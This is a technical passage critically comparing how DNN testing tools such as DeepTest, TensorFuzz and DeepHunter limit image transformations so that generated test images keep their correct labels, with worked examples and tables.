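With an original error of 0.06 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest accepts a setting only if its average error is between 0.03 and 0.09. If rotating the images by 6° gives an average error of 0.08, the difference is 0.02, so DeepTest accepts the setting and reports every image rotated by 6° that breaks the λ rule. If rotating them by 30° gives an average error of 0.20, the difference is 0.14, so DeepTest discards all the images rotated by 30°, however badly the network did on any one of them.

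The reasoning behind this is sensible but limited. If rotating the image by 30° changes the correct steering angle on most images, even a perfect network's predictions will differ from the old angles, and its average error will rise. A large rise is therefore a warning that the old angles no longer apply.

But the average error also rises when the old angles are still correct and the network is bad at the task. Two imaginary networks, A and B, both have an average error of 0.06 on the original pictures. A tester brightens 1,000 pictures by 100 grey levels, and the driver's angle is still right for all of them. Network A is off by 15° on 50 of the brightened pictures and network B on 500, and both still average 0.06 on the rest.

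| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a 15° error | 50 | 500 |
| Mean squared error for the setting | 0.075 | 0.21 |
| Rise over the original error | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Passes the filter at ε = 0.03? | yes | no |
| Those errors that DeepTest reports | 50 | 0 |

B makes ten times as many serious errors, but none of them are reported for this setting. With these values, no more than 30% of the images in a setting that passes the filter can be failures, because each reported failure has a squared error above 0.30 and the setting's average cannot exceed 0.09. If the network fails on more than 30% of the images, the filter removes the setting from the report.

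The circularity is a serious flaw in a method for setting bounds. Whether a transformed picture still requires the same steering angle depends on the picture and the road, not on which network is being tested. Yet under this rule, a 12° rotation can be inside the bounds for Rambo and outside them for Epoch. Retraining a network can also change its bounds, because the filter may start to include settings it used to exclude when the network failed on them too often. The improved network could then have more reported failures than the old one.

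The filter can also err in the other direction because it uses averages. Shifting the image to the right may make little difference on an empty straight road but a lot in a narrow lane, where it looks as if the car has drifted left. NVIDIA's engineers relabelled their shifted training images for this reason. If the shift makes little difference for most of the 1,000 seeds, the setting passes, and the few images that needed a new steering angle count as failures. Tian and colleagues show such a case among their false alarms. The tool reported an error on an image shifted by (50, 50) pixels, although Epoch's steering angle was safe.

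The results make it hard to tell what the filter removed. At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the paper lists 13 rotation errors for Epoch and a dash for each of the other two networks. The dash for Chauffeur could mean that it handled rotated images well, or that it handled them so badly that the filter removed the angles at which it failed. The paper breaks the failures down by transformation and network, but does not list the parameter values that passed the filter.

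The published 0.06 may be the square root of the mean squared error, because the scripts in ARiSE-Lab's repository that reproduce the networks' accuracy take that root and print it under the label "mse". The true mean squared error would then be 0.0036. If the team used that smaller figure in both rules, λ = 5 would allow an error of only 3.4°, and ε = 0.03 would let the mean squared error grow more than ninefold before the filter removed anything. The filter would discard far fewer settings, and the 30% ceiling would no longer apply, but B could still have fewer recorded errors than A if B's errors were large enough.

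### Rain, fog and combined transformations

The filter applies only to the seven simple transformations. It does not cover DeepTest's artificial rain and fog, which are made with Adobe Photoshop effects, or its combinations of simple transformations, which come from a search guided by neuron coverage. At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors across the three networks, and only 330 came from simple transformations. About 95% of the errors therefore never went through the filter, with 4,448 from fog, 820 from the guided search and 741 from rain.

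Tian and colleagues argue that rain and fog should not change the steering angle. This judgement about the scene is the right kind of reason for a bound, and it exposes the filter's weakness. Epoch's mean squared error was 0.18 on foggy pictures and 0.10 on the originals. The difference of 0.08 is well above the filter's limit of 0.03, so the filter would have discarded Epoch's fog failures if the team had applied it consistently. They kept those failures because they had independent grounds for thinking that the correct angle stays the same in fog, but the filter cannot use such grounds for the other transformations.

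DeepTest exempts the guided search from the error filter because each of its images combines several transformations, so the team had no single setting whose average error they could check. This practical difficulty doesn't make the images any safer, and they need a check more than any others.

The search takes the image on top of a stack, picks two transformations and their parameters at random, and applies the transformations one after the other. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, the search adds it to the test set and puts it on top of the stack. It saves the two transformations that worked and tries them again before picking others. In the released scripts, the search drops an image after ten failed attempts and returns to the previous one.

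DeepTest sets no limit on the total change that can accumulate in an image, since it has no equivalent of DeepHunter's rule of one affine transformation per image. The only constraint is that each new image must activate a new neuron, which badly distorted images may do easily.

From 100 seeds, the search generated 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. These are averages of between two and nine images per seed, but some seeds probably have much longer chains of alterations. The longest chains probably come from the earliest seeds, because the search works on each seed until it finds no new neurons to activate, and the most neurons are still unactivated at the start.

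The guided search does not use the published table either. Its scripts contain these ranges:

| Transformation | Published table | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels | −50 to 49 pixels |
| Scaling | 1.5 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Shearing | −1.0 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Rotation | 3° to 30° | −30° to 29° |
| Contrast | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness | +10 to +100 | −21 to +20 |

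These ranges allow changes in both directions, and most are milder, which would make sense if the team expected the changes to accumulate. Contrast is an exception. A gain of 0.1 compresses pixel values from 0 to 255 into about 26 near-black levels, and it is doubtful that a person could steer by the resulting image. Chauffeur's script also appears to have a bug. It returns to the unaltered image before applying the second transformation, so the first has no effect. Changes still accumulate across rounds, but each round adds one transformation instead of two.

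### The manual check

Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reported errors by hand and found 130 in which the network's answer was safe.

| Source of the image | Reported errors | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| All | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

The overall rate of false reports, 2.1%, is low mostly because of the fog errors. Most of these came from one network, Rambo, which produced 4,112 of them, nearly two thirds of all the errors DeepTest reported. For the simple transformations, where the ranges and the filter were meant to limit false reports, about one report in twelve was false.

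The higher rate doesn't prove that the filter made the results worse, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. The team checked only the errors that DeepTest reported. Checking a sample from the discarded settings would have shown how many real failures the filter had thrown away.

The check also depends on the judgement of DeepTest's developers, who call it subjective and approximate. They say that all of them reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms. They judged whether the network's steering angle was safe, which is slightly different from whether the original angle was still correct. If an image is tilted so far that no angle is clearly right, and the network outputs a hard left, a reviewer may well call that unsafe and leave it on the list of failures. The 130 false alarms are therefore best treated as a minimum count of false failures.

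### Are the pictures realistic?

The main published criticism came within months, when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that a car's camera will rarely record an affine-transformed scene and that DeepTest's weather looks artificial. Its fog resembles a dimmed photograph with smoke mixed in. Its rain is a set of lines drawn over a dry scene, while real rain wets the lens and blurs the view. When a network fails on such an image, they argued, it is hard to know whether the network or the test is at fault. The survey *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) repeated the argument.

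The objection is strongest for the fog results. Rambo's 4,112 failures could mean that the model is dangerous in fog, or that something about the Photoshop effect disrupts a network that works on differences between frames.

The images' lack of realism is a weaker objection to the labels, because a picture can look fake and still show clearly where the lane goes. If a person could easily steer by it and the network turns the wrong way, the network has made a mistake, though perhaps not one it would make in real fog.

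Zhang and colleagues proposed replacing the effects with a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce convincing images by training against a second model that learns to detect fakes. They trained it on ordinary driving footage and YouTube videos of snow and heavy rain, then used it to turn sunny frames into snowy or rainy ones. The results look much better than drawn lines. But the model simply outputs a snowy version, so there is no parameter to bound, and the label stays correct only if the model leaves the road where it was. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, which the paper describes as visually similar to the real videos and faithful to the shapes of roads and trees.

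DeepRoad's results have the same ambiguity that the paper identifies in DeepTest. DeepRoad reports an inconsistency when the angle for the altered frame differs from the angle for the original by more than a chosen bound, and it tries bounds of 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°. For a network called Autumn, the rain images produced 5,279 inconsistencies at all four bounds, so its angle must have changed by more than 40° on each of those frames. DeepTest gives the full range from left to right in the competition as 50°. Autumn may steer very badly in rain, but it is at least as plausible that some artefact of the generated images made its output meaningless.

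Tian and colleagues had already conceded part of DeepRoad's point in their list of limitations. They wrote that their synthetic rain and fog might never occur exactly in nature, because of factors such as the sun's position and the size of the drops, and they expected better image processing to make the images more realistic.

One experiment in DeepTest partly supports the use of the fog images. The team retrained Epoch on its original data plus two thirds of the artificial rain and fog images, using the steering angles from the unaltered pictures, and tested it on the remaining third. Its error on foggy images fell from 0.18 to 0.10, the same as its original error in clear weather, so the fog evidently left enough of the road visible for a network to recover the original steering angle. The test was lenient, though, because the team split the images at random. Neighbouring video frames are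 nearly identical, so many test images probably had a near-duplicate in the training set.

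## Pixel-change limits and the single affine transformation in TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

DeepTest's filter can evaluate a transformation only after the network has processed a batch of altered images. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter instead compare the pixels of each generated image with those of an earlier version of the same image, so their limits do not depend on the network being tested. Whether these limits keep the label correct depends on how well the number of changed pixels, or the size of the largest change, predicts what a person will see.

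### TensorFuzz's two kinds of noise

TensorFuzz alters images by adding white noise, an independent random number for each pixel. In the simpler of its two versions, the user sets the strength of the noise added in each round, but the accumulated noise has no limit. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so if one round typically shifts a pixel by 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, 25 rounds typically shift it by about 0.5, which leaves the picture mostly noise.

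The other version limits the L-infinity distance from the seed. Suppose the limit is 0.4, and earlier noise has raised a pixel from 0.5 in the seed to 0.8. Adding the next random number, 0.3, would raise it to 1.1, which is 0.6 above the seed value, so TensorFuzz cuts the total change to 0.4 and sets the pixel to 0.9. Both versions also keep every pixel within the range of values in the training images.

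The limit matters because TensorFuzz tends to build long chains of alterations. It is more likely to pick recently added images to alter next, which Odena and Goodfellow found faster than picking every image with equal probability.

Some searches do not need a limit. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately poorly written formula that could produce "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. This is an error whatever the image shows, so the image's label doesn't matter. TensorFuzz found such an error in all ten runs, while a random search found none in 100,000 samples per run.

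### The limit of 0.4

Odena and Goodfellow applied the limit in an experiment on quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. They reduced the numbers in a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 from the seed images and found disagreements for 70% of the seeds it tried. A random search with the same number of alterations found none.

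They explained that they stayed close to the seeds because nearly all such images clearly belong to one class. A disagreement between the two versions about "out-of-domain garbage data with no true class" is less interesting. The tool compares two networks, as DeepXplore does, so the seed's label need not remain correct, and a 3 that has turned into a clear 5 would still be a fair test.

Odena and Goodfellow support their claim about clear classes with one example picture and no human check. They also don't say what scale the 0.4 refers to. On a 0–255 scale, it would be less than half a grey level, too little to matter. On a 0–1 scale, it allows each pixel to change by 102 grey levels, and on the also common −1 to 1 scale, by 51. The difference between 102 and 51 matters because the evidence from human readers supports opposite conclusions for the two values.

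### How people read altered digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the digit that people see while keeping the pixel changes small. They were looking for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the network's answer does not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

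Their program started with 100 MNIST test images. For each one, it searched the training set for a different digit of similar shape, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing to improve the match. It then moved each pixel of the original towards the matching image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

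Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The last two columns below show how often the altered digits got a new label. The other columns show how visible the old and new strokes can be, based on a simple calculation that assumes pure white strokes on a pure black background.

| L-infinity limit (0–1 scale) | Contrast of a faded old stroke | Contrast of an added stroke | New label, by program | New label, by hand |
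|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, an editor can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black around it from 0 to 0.4, which leaves the stroke only 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. The editor can also draw a new stroke with a value of 0.4 on untouched black elsewhere, giving it twice the contrast of the old one. For a limit of ε, the old stroke keeps a contrast of at least 1 − 2ε and a new one reaches at most ε, so the two are equal when ε is one third. Real digits have grey edges and people don't read by contrast alone, but the jump from 26% to 88% as the limit crosses one third fits the calculation well.

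If TensorFuzz's 0.4 is on a 0–1 scale, a person was able to change the label of most digits within a limit of the same size. If it is on a scale from −1 to 1, it corresponds to 0.2 in the table. Tramèr and colleagues did not test that value on people. However, the old strokes would remain three times as visible as any new ones, so far fewer labels would probably change.

Besides producing false failures, a limit that is too wide can hide real ones. If the test generator keeps the original label, a network can pass by ignoring a change that people can see. The experiment by Tramèr and colleagues included a digit classifier that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change within 0.4. On their 100 program-made images at that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96 times but agreed with the human readers on only 63% of the images. An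 oracle that required the original label would report four failures, whereas the human labels imply 37. On the hand-made images, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time.

Replacing L-infinity with another measure would not easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any image, every image with the same label is closer than every image with a different label. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance, a programmer could store one example of each digit and correctly label any new image by its nearest stored example. A test generator with a perfect measure of label preservation would therefore already contain a perfect classifier.

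### Random noise compared with deliberate changes

Tramèr's team chose every pixel change to turn one digit into another, while TensorFuzz adds noise that follows no particular shape. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel may change by more than 0.4, and many rounds of noise have pushed every pixel to one end of its allowed range. About half the background pixels are then black and half have a value of 0.4, so the background averages 0.2. By the same reasoning, the strokes average 0.8. The picture looks heavily speckled, but the digit stands out clearly.

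Random noise is also very unlikely to produce a new stroke. If each background pixel has an even chance of being bright, the chance that 25 particular pixels are all bright is about 1 in 34 million, and the pixels around them would also have to stay fairly dark for a line to be visible. Even with many places where a new stroke could change a digit, noise would rarely produce one.

The same contrast appears in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original. The pineapple was obvious, but the noise was imperceptible. They also cite an experiment in which a patterned change of at most 16 grey levels made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same strength did not.

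This evidence makes Odena and Goodfellow's claim plausible for a typical noisy image near a seed, but the images that TensorFuzz reports are not typical. The tool keeps noisy images that produce unusual activity inside the network, adds more noise to them, and reports only those on which the network's 32-bit and 16-bit versions disagree. The lower precision changes the scores very little, so the versions should disagree only when two labels are almost tied. Some of these images may also be ambiguous to people. Showing people a sample would settle whether the claim holds for the images TensorFuzz reports.

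### DeepHunter's pixel limit

DeepHunter's oracle, like DLFuzz's, usually compares one network's answers before and after an image is transformed. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, therefore requires every transformation to leave the correct label unchanged, which is a stricter guarantee than TensorFuzz's quantisation experiment needs.

For pixel-value transformations, DeepHunter combines L0 and L-infinity. It accepts a generated image *s*′ made from a reference image *s* under this rule:

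$$\begin{cases} L_\infty(s,s') \le 255 & \text{if } L_0(s,s') < \alpha \cdot \text{size}(s) \\ L_\infty(s,s') < \beta \cdot 255 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here size(*s*) is the number of pixels in the image, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1, unrelated to the contrast and brightness settings with the same letters. If only a few pixels have changed, they may take any value; otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255 grey levels.

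The 2018 description of DeepHunter does not give values for the two constants. Yuan, Pang and Wang ran DeepHunter to compare it with their own tool in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021), and give its defaults as α = 0.02 and β = 0.2. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels, and 2% of that is 15.68, so up to 15 pixels can change by any amount. When 16 or more change, each must change by less than 51 grey levels. This is the same as TensorFuzz's limit if TensorFuzz scales pixels from −1 to 1, and half of it if the scale is 0 to 1.

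| Change to a white digit on black | Pixels changed | Largest change | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 black pixels turn white | 15 | 255 | yes |
| 16 black pixels turn white | 16 | 255 | no |
| Brightness +50 | almost all | 50 | yes |
| Brightness +51 | almost all | 51 | no |
| Contrast multiplied by 0.9 | the strokes | about 26 | yes |
| Contrast multiplied by 0.8 | the strokes | 51 | no |

The brightness limit looks safe for digits. Raising a black background to 50 makes it dark grey, and the white strokes remain easy to read. The allowance for changing a few pixels by any amount is more doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues tried to change which digit people saw by altering as few pixels as possible, with no limit on how much each one changed. Their program split the difference between two digits into clusters of neighbouring pixels and tried to keep only the clusters needed. It succeeded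 on 55 of 100 images, changing a mean of 26 pixels and a median of 25. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

DeepHunter's limit of 15 pixels is below all of these figures, but not far below. Half of the successful changes needed 25 pixels or fewer, and the program did not always find the smallest change that would work. If a stroke is two pixels wide, 15 pixels are enough to draw a line about seven pixels long, which could close the top of an open 4 and make it look like a 9. The 2% rule therefore permits some changes that alter a digit's label, although the changed pixels would have to be in exactly the right place.

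On larger images, the same percentage allows many more pixels to change. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so DeepHunter could freely change 1,003 of them. That is enough to cover a 31 × 31 pixel square and hide a small object, such as a distant bird. Because α is a fraction of the whole frame, the limit does not depend on how much of the frame the labelled object occupies.

DeepHunter's changes to brightness, contrast and blur usually affect far more than 2% of the pixels, so the limit of 51 grey levels applies to them. Of its transformations, only noise that changes a few scattered pixels can avoid this limit, and scattered pixels seldom form a line.

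However, they can form a pattern when a search keeps adding to its earlier results. *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results*, a web page that accompanies the tool, describes a handwritten 3 that went through 14 intermediate versions, all of which the network classified correctly. The network misclassified the final version, in which dots around the 3 formed a shape like a dotted rectangle or a zero. The page presents this as an advantage of coverage-guided search, because random changes without guidance would be very unlikely to produce such an image.

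The example also weakens the argument that noise is safe because it has no shape. Most people would probably still call the image a 3 inside a dotted frame, and it is reasonable to count the network's answer as an error. But if the dots had formed a solid ring, it would be hard to say whether the picture showed a 3, a 0 or neither. With the default constants and no affine step in between, at most 15 one-pixel dots could be bright, but any number of fainter dots would pass as long as each stayed below the limit of 51 levels.

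Yuan and colleagues object to pixel limits in general. They show a handwritten 1 with most of its stroke erased and another rotated and resized. The erased version differs from the original in fewer pixels, yet only the rotated one still reads as a 1. They add that the result depends heavily on the chosen thresholds. The criticism holds for the erased digit if few enough pixels changed that DeepHunter would let them change freely. The rotated digit is weaker evidence against DeepHunter, which handles rotation under a separate rule.

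### One affine transformation per image

DeepHunter's limit of one affine transformation applies to an image's whole history. The full procedure works like this:

1. DeepHunter starts with the seed as its reference image. It may apply either kind of transformation.
2. After a pixel-value transformation, it compares the result with the reference image and accepts it only if the change satisfies the pixel rule.
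3. After an affine transformation, it uses the transformed image as the new reference.
4. From then on, it applies only pixel-value transformations to that image and its descendants, and compares them with the new reference.

DeepHunter has to change the reference image because an affine transformation alone uses up the whole pixel-change allowance. For example, moving a 20-pixel-tall white stroke one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels by 255 levels each. If DeepHunter kept comparing the image with the seed, it would have to reject every later change, even a brightening of one grey level.

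The algorithm printed in the 2018 description appears to apply the pixel test to the affine step as well. The accompanying explanation applies the pixel limits only to changes in pixel values, and Yuan and colleagues describe the tool the same way. This reading is more plausible, because the algorithm as printed would reject the shifted stroke and nearly every other useful movement of a digit, including almost any rotation.

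A tool can exceed its limits on pixel changes if it resets the reference image after a rotation. Suppose it freely changes 15 pixels of a digit, rotates the digit by a few degrees, and measures later changes from the result. It could then change another 15 pixels, for a total of 30, which is more than the 26 that Tramèr's program needed on average to change a digit. Likewise, brightening by 50 levels before the rotation and 50 after it would add up to 100. A tool can prevent this by carrying its earlier totals forward, or by applying the same rotation to the untouched seed and measuring later changes from that.

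Xie and colleagues call the single-affine rule conservative. They justify it by their experience that repeated affine transformations often produced invalid images, but they give no figures. *DeepEvolution* (2019), a later tool, adopted the same restriction for much the same reason.

The reasoning is sound within its limits. Repeated enlargements accumulate, as repeated rotations do, so three enlargements by a factor of 1.5 make an object more than three times its original size. Repeated shifts can push part of an object out of the frame, and a later shift in the opposite direction cannot restore it. Each rotation also recalculates the pixel values on the new grid, which usually blurs the picture slightly.

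But limiting the number of transformations does not limit how strong each one is. A single 180° rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Only the range of each parameter can prevent this, and neither the 2018 description nor the paper by Xie, Chen and colleagues states those ranges. Without them, the one-transformation rule can guarantee only that the change is no larger than the largest single transformation.

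The rule also excludes many harmless images. Some people write digits that are both small and slanted, but DeepHunter cannot imitate them because it can scale or shear a seed but not do both. It also cannot rotate an image by 5° and then shift it by one pixel, although this combination would hardly ever change a digit's label.

Limiting the total transformation would fit the purpose better. Any series of affine transformations is equivalent to a single one, whose matrix is the product of the separate matrices after each is given a third row of 0, 0, 1. A program could calculate this matrix after every step and check the overall rotation, scale, shear and shift against fixed ranges. Two rotations of 5° would count as one of 10°, and a rotation followed by its reverse would count as about 0°. This would allow combinations of small transformations but stop them from adding up to a large one,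 though somebody would still have to choose ranges that suit the images.

### The validity ratio of up to 98%

In their 2019 conference paper on DeepHunter, Xie and colleagues report a validity ratio of up to 98%, the best published figure in favour of the tool's bounds. They count a generated image as valid only if it keeps the same meaning as its seed. The ratio therefore measures label preservation, a stricter standard than validity in Riccio and Tonella's sense.

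"Up to" means that 98% is the highest result, not the average. It also measures the whole strategy, including the pixel limits, the affine ranges and the rule of one affine transformation. To measure how much that rule contributes, an experimenter would have to allow two or three affine steps, keep everything else the same, and ask people to label both sets of images.

Even a ratio of 98% can leave a large share of false failures. Suppose a tool generates 10,000 images and 200 of them have acquired a new label. If the network reads all 200 correctly, the tool reports 200 false failures. The effect on the whole list depends on how often the network misreads the other 9,800 images:

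| Errors on the other 9,800 images | True failures | False failures | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
| 3% | 294 | 200 | 40% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

The same set of images is therefore much less useful for testing a good network than a bad one. When a network makes few mistakes, most of the listed failures are the tool's own errors, so a bound that was adequate for the networks of 2019 could be too loose for a more accurate network.

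A tool can also achieve a high ratio by changing its seeds very little. One that returned exact copies would score 100% but find no failures, so the ratio needs to be read alongside the number of distinct true failures.

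## The five sets of bounds compared on the same image

The five tools limit different quantities, so the numbers alone don't show which tool is strictest.

| Tool | What it limits | Number | One step or whole sequence | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | the kind of change: uniform lighting, one rectangle, or small dark patches | step size of 10, pixel values from 0 to 255 | each step, with no limit on the total | a camera could produce the image |
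| DeepTest | the strength of each transformation | for example, rotation 3° to 30° and brightness +10 to +100; filter at ε = 0.03 | one transformation; the guided search has other ranges for each step and no limit on the total | the image is realistic, and the network's average error has not risen too far |
| DLFuzz | L2 distance divided by the seed's L2 size | under 0.02 | whole sequence, but not the reported failures | people cannot see the change |
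| TensorFuzz | the largest change to any pixel | 0.4, on an unstated scale | whole sequence | the image clearly belongs to one class |
| DeepHunter | pixel changes, and the number of affine transformations | under 2% of pixels by any amount, or every pixel by under 51 levels; one affine transformation | pixel changes since the affine step; affine transformations over the whole sequence | the meaning stays the same; repeated affine steps often gave invalid images |

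### Four changes to two images

Applying the same changes to the same images gives a fairer comparison, and two simplified greyscale images are enough. One is a 28 × 28 digit 1, drawn as a white bar 4 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background. The other is a 640 × 480 driving frame, with sky in the top half (pixel value 180) and road in the bottom half (pixel value 120).

The four changes are brightening every pixel by 60, rotating by 25°, blacking out a 5 × 5 patch, and rotating twice by 20° in the same direction. The patch covers the middle of the bar in the digit and a piece of road in the frame.

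Brightening the digit raises its 704 black pixels by 60 and leaves its 80 white pixels at 255, the maximum. The L2 distance between the two images is 60 × √704, or about 1,592, and the L2 size of the original is 255 × √80, or about 2,281. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.70, and DLFuzz limits this ratio to 0.02. The table below gives the same measures for all four changes. The rotation figures assume that each pixel of a rotated digit is fully black or fully white, and that the software fills the empty corners of a rotated frame with black.

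| Change | Digit: pixels changed | Digit: largest change | Digit: ratio | Frame: pixels changed | Frame: largest change | Frame: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness +60 | 704 (90%) | 60 | 0.70 | all | 60 | 0.39 |
| Rotation by 25° | 84 (11%) | 255 | 1.03 | 30% | 180 | 0.42 |
| Black 5 × 5 patch | 20 (2.6%) | 255 | 0.50 | 25 (0.008%) | 120 | 0.007 |
| Two rotations by 20° | 110 (14%) | 255 | 1.17 | 44% | 180 | 0.49 |

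DeepXplore and DeepTest permit only the transformations on their lists. For the other three tools, each verdict comes from applying the tool's rule to the change, even if the tool doesn't include that transformation.

| Change | DeepXplore | DeepTest | DLFuzz | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness +60 | yes | yes, if the filter keeps the setting | no | only if pixels run from 0 to 1 | no |
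| Rotation by 25° | no | in the guided search | no | no | if its rotation range reaches 25° |
| Black 5 × 5 patch | yes, if its rectangle can be that large | no | digit no, frame yes | no | digit no, frame yes |
| Two rotations by 20° | no | in the guided search | no | no | no |

For DLFuzz, "no" means only that the search would not continue from the image.

**Brightness.** DeepTest's table lists +60 as one of its ten settings, and DeepXplore can reach it in six lighting steps of 10. DeepHunter's limit is slightly below 60, while TensorFuzz's is either 102 levels or 51, depending on the scale. DLFuzz is far stricter and would allow a uniform shift of only about 3 levels on the frame and less than 2 on the digit. The stricter limits aren't needed to keep the labels correct here, because the brightened digit still has a contrast of 195 levels between stroke and background, and the road and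 sky differ by 60 levels, as before.

The tools that measure pixel differences reject the 25° rotation of the 1 because it moves high-contrast edges. DLFuzz's ratio is above 1 for the rotated digit, compared with exactly 1 for a completely black image. DeepHunter handles affine transformations separately, so whether it accepts the rotation depends on its rotation range. DeepTest's table lists rotations in steps of 3°, which include 24° and 27° but not 25°. Only the guided search can choose 25°.

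Each of these rules gives the digit and the frame the same verdict, although the two need different ones. A 1 that leans by 25° is still a 1, but the correct steering angle is hard to determine when the horizon is tilted by 25°. DeepTest's error filter might have caught the problem in the frame, but it doesn't apply to the guided search.

The patch blackens 20 of the digit's white pixels, but DeepHunter lets only 15 change freely. If the patch were one pixel to the side, so that it missed one column of the bar, it would blacken only 15 and DeepHunter would accept the image. Most people would probably read both versions as a 1.

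The same patch covers only a tiny part of the frame. DeepHunter would let 6,143 pixels change freely, and DLFuzz's ratio is well under its limit because the unchanged pixels make the denominator so large. DLFuzz would even accept a black square of 14 × 14 pixels on the grey road, which would be easy to see, so a small ratio does not guarantee an invisible change. TensorFuzz rejects the patch in both images because its limit applies to each pixel separately.

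DeepTest's guided search can rotate an image by 40° in two steps but not in one. DeepHunter rejects a second rotation of any size. TensorFuzz and DLFuzz would measure the total change from the seed, so splitting the rotation makes no difference.

### What would support each reason

Physical realism is the main reason for DeepXplore's constraints and DeepTest's choice of transformations. Supporting a claim of realism would require measurements from real cameras, such as how far a mount tilts in use, how much exposure varies, and how much of the picture a spot of dirt covers. If a car's camera never tilted by more than 3°, a 25° rotation would be unrealistic for that camera. Each image's label would still need a separate check.

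DLFuzz's limit is meant to keep changes invisible. To test whether it does, researchers could show people a seed and its altered copy in random order and ask which is the copy. If the changes are invisible, people should choose correctly only about half the time, as they would by guessing. A bound that passes this test gives good grounds for keeping the seed's label, but it also excludes harmless visible changes such as the brightening above.

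Odena and Goodfellow wanted images with an unambiguous class. Researchers could check this by having people label a sample of generated images without seeing the seeds, then measuring how often the labels agree. Any agreed label is enough for TensorFuzz's comparison of two networks, but for DeepHunter it would have to match the seed's label. In both cases the sample should include the reported failures.

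Xie and colleagues base DeepHunter's limit of one affine transformation on their own experience. Counts of invalid images after one, two and three transformations would support the limit only if each sequence had the same total effect. Otherwise, two rotations by 20° might produce more invalid images than one because the image has turned twice as far.

DeepTest's filter relies on the network's own error, so testing the filter requires correct steering angles from another source. Drivers could choose angles for a sample of altered frames, including frames from settings that the filter discarded. If the filter works as intended, the drivers' angles should differ from the original ones mostly in the discarded settings. An easier check is to run the filter with several networks and see whether it discards the same settings for each.

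### How later tools reused the limits

Several later tools use DeepHunter's pixel rule, usually without new evidence for its numbers. Demir, Eniser and Sen (2020) applied it in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, which divides an image into nine regions and changes the brightness, contrast or blur of one region at a time. They wanted to avoid unrealistic images and having to remove them by hand, but they gave no new reason for the size of the limits and did not report the values.

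Changing one region at a time also changes what the limit permits. Brightening an entire black background by 50 levels adds no shape, but brightening only one square region of it equally creates a faint square with visible edges, which might affect a network differently. DeepHunter's rule accepts both changes with its default constants.

An earlier version of the paper, *DeepSmartFuzzer* (2019), reported that about 6% of the generated digits caused errors in LeNet-1 with two of the coverage measures and 17% to 18% did with two others, although all four used the same borrowed limits. Two tools with identical bounds can therefore report very different numbers of failures if they search differently.

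Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same two-part formula and cited DeepSmartFuzzer for it. They tested networks for digits, small photographs and full-size ImageNet photographs. They mainly used brightness, contrast and blur because, they argued, affine transformations may make an image unrecognisable. The same concern led Xie and colleagues to allow only one affine transformation. Li, Wong and colleagues' stricter approach also excludes small, harmless rotations.

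Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) gave a new reason for their bounds on shifts in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, which studies networks that find people in crowded scenes. They limited shifts to between 0 and 2 pixels because their network, YOLOv3, uses filters that read 3 × 3 blocks of pixels. A shift of this size changes what each filter in the first layer receives. This reason is about what might affect the network rather than what a person would recognise, but such a small shift is also very unlikely to change what a photograph shows.

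Their other ranges were much wider. They multiplied brightness by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 gives a black image, and scaled images to between 0.5 and 1 times their original size. An adapted version of DeepHunter's rule then rejected images that had changed too much. With DeepHunter's default constants, an image with many white pixels would fail whenever the brightness factor was 0.8 or lower, so the usable brightness range could be much narrower than the stated one.

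The adaptation must have treated some changes separately, because the tool also flips images horizontally, and a flipped photograph would usually fail a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Scaling and cropping came after the check, so the rule did not limit them. In a second round of testing, the tool compared each image with its altered version from the first round instead of the original, so the changes could accumulate.

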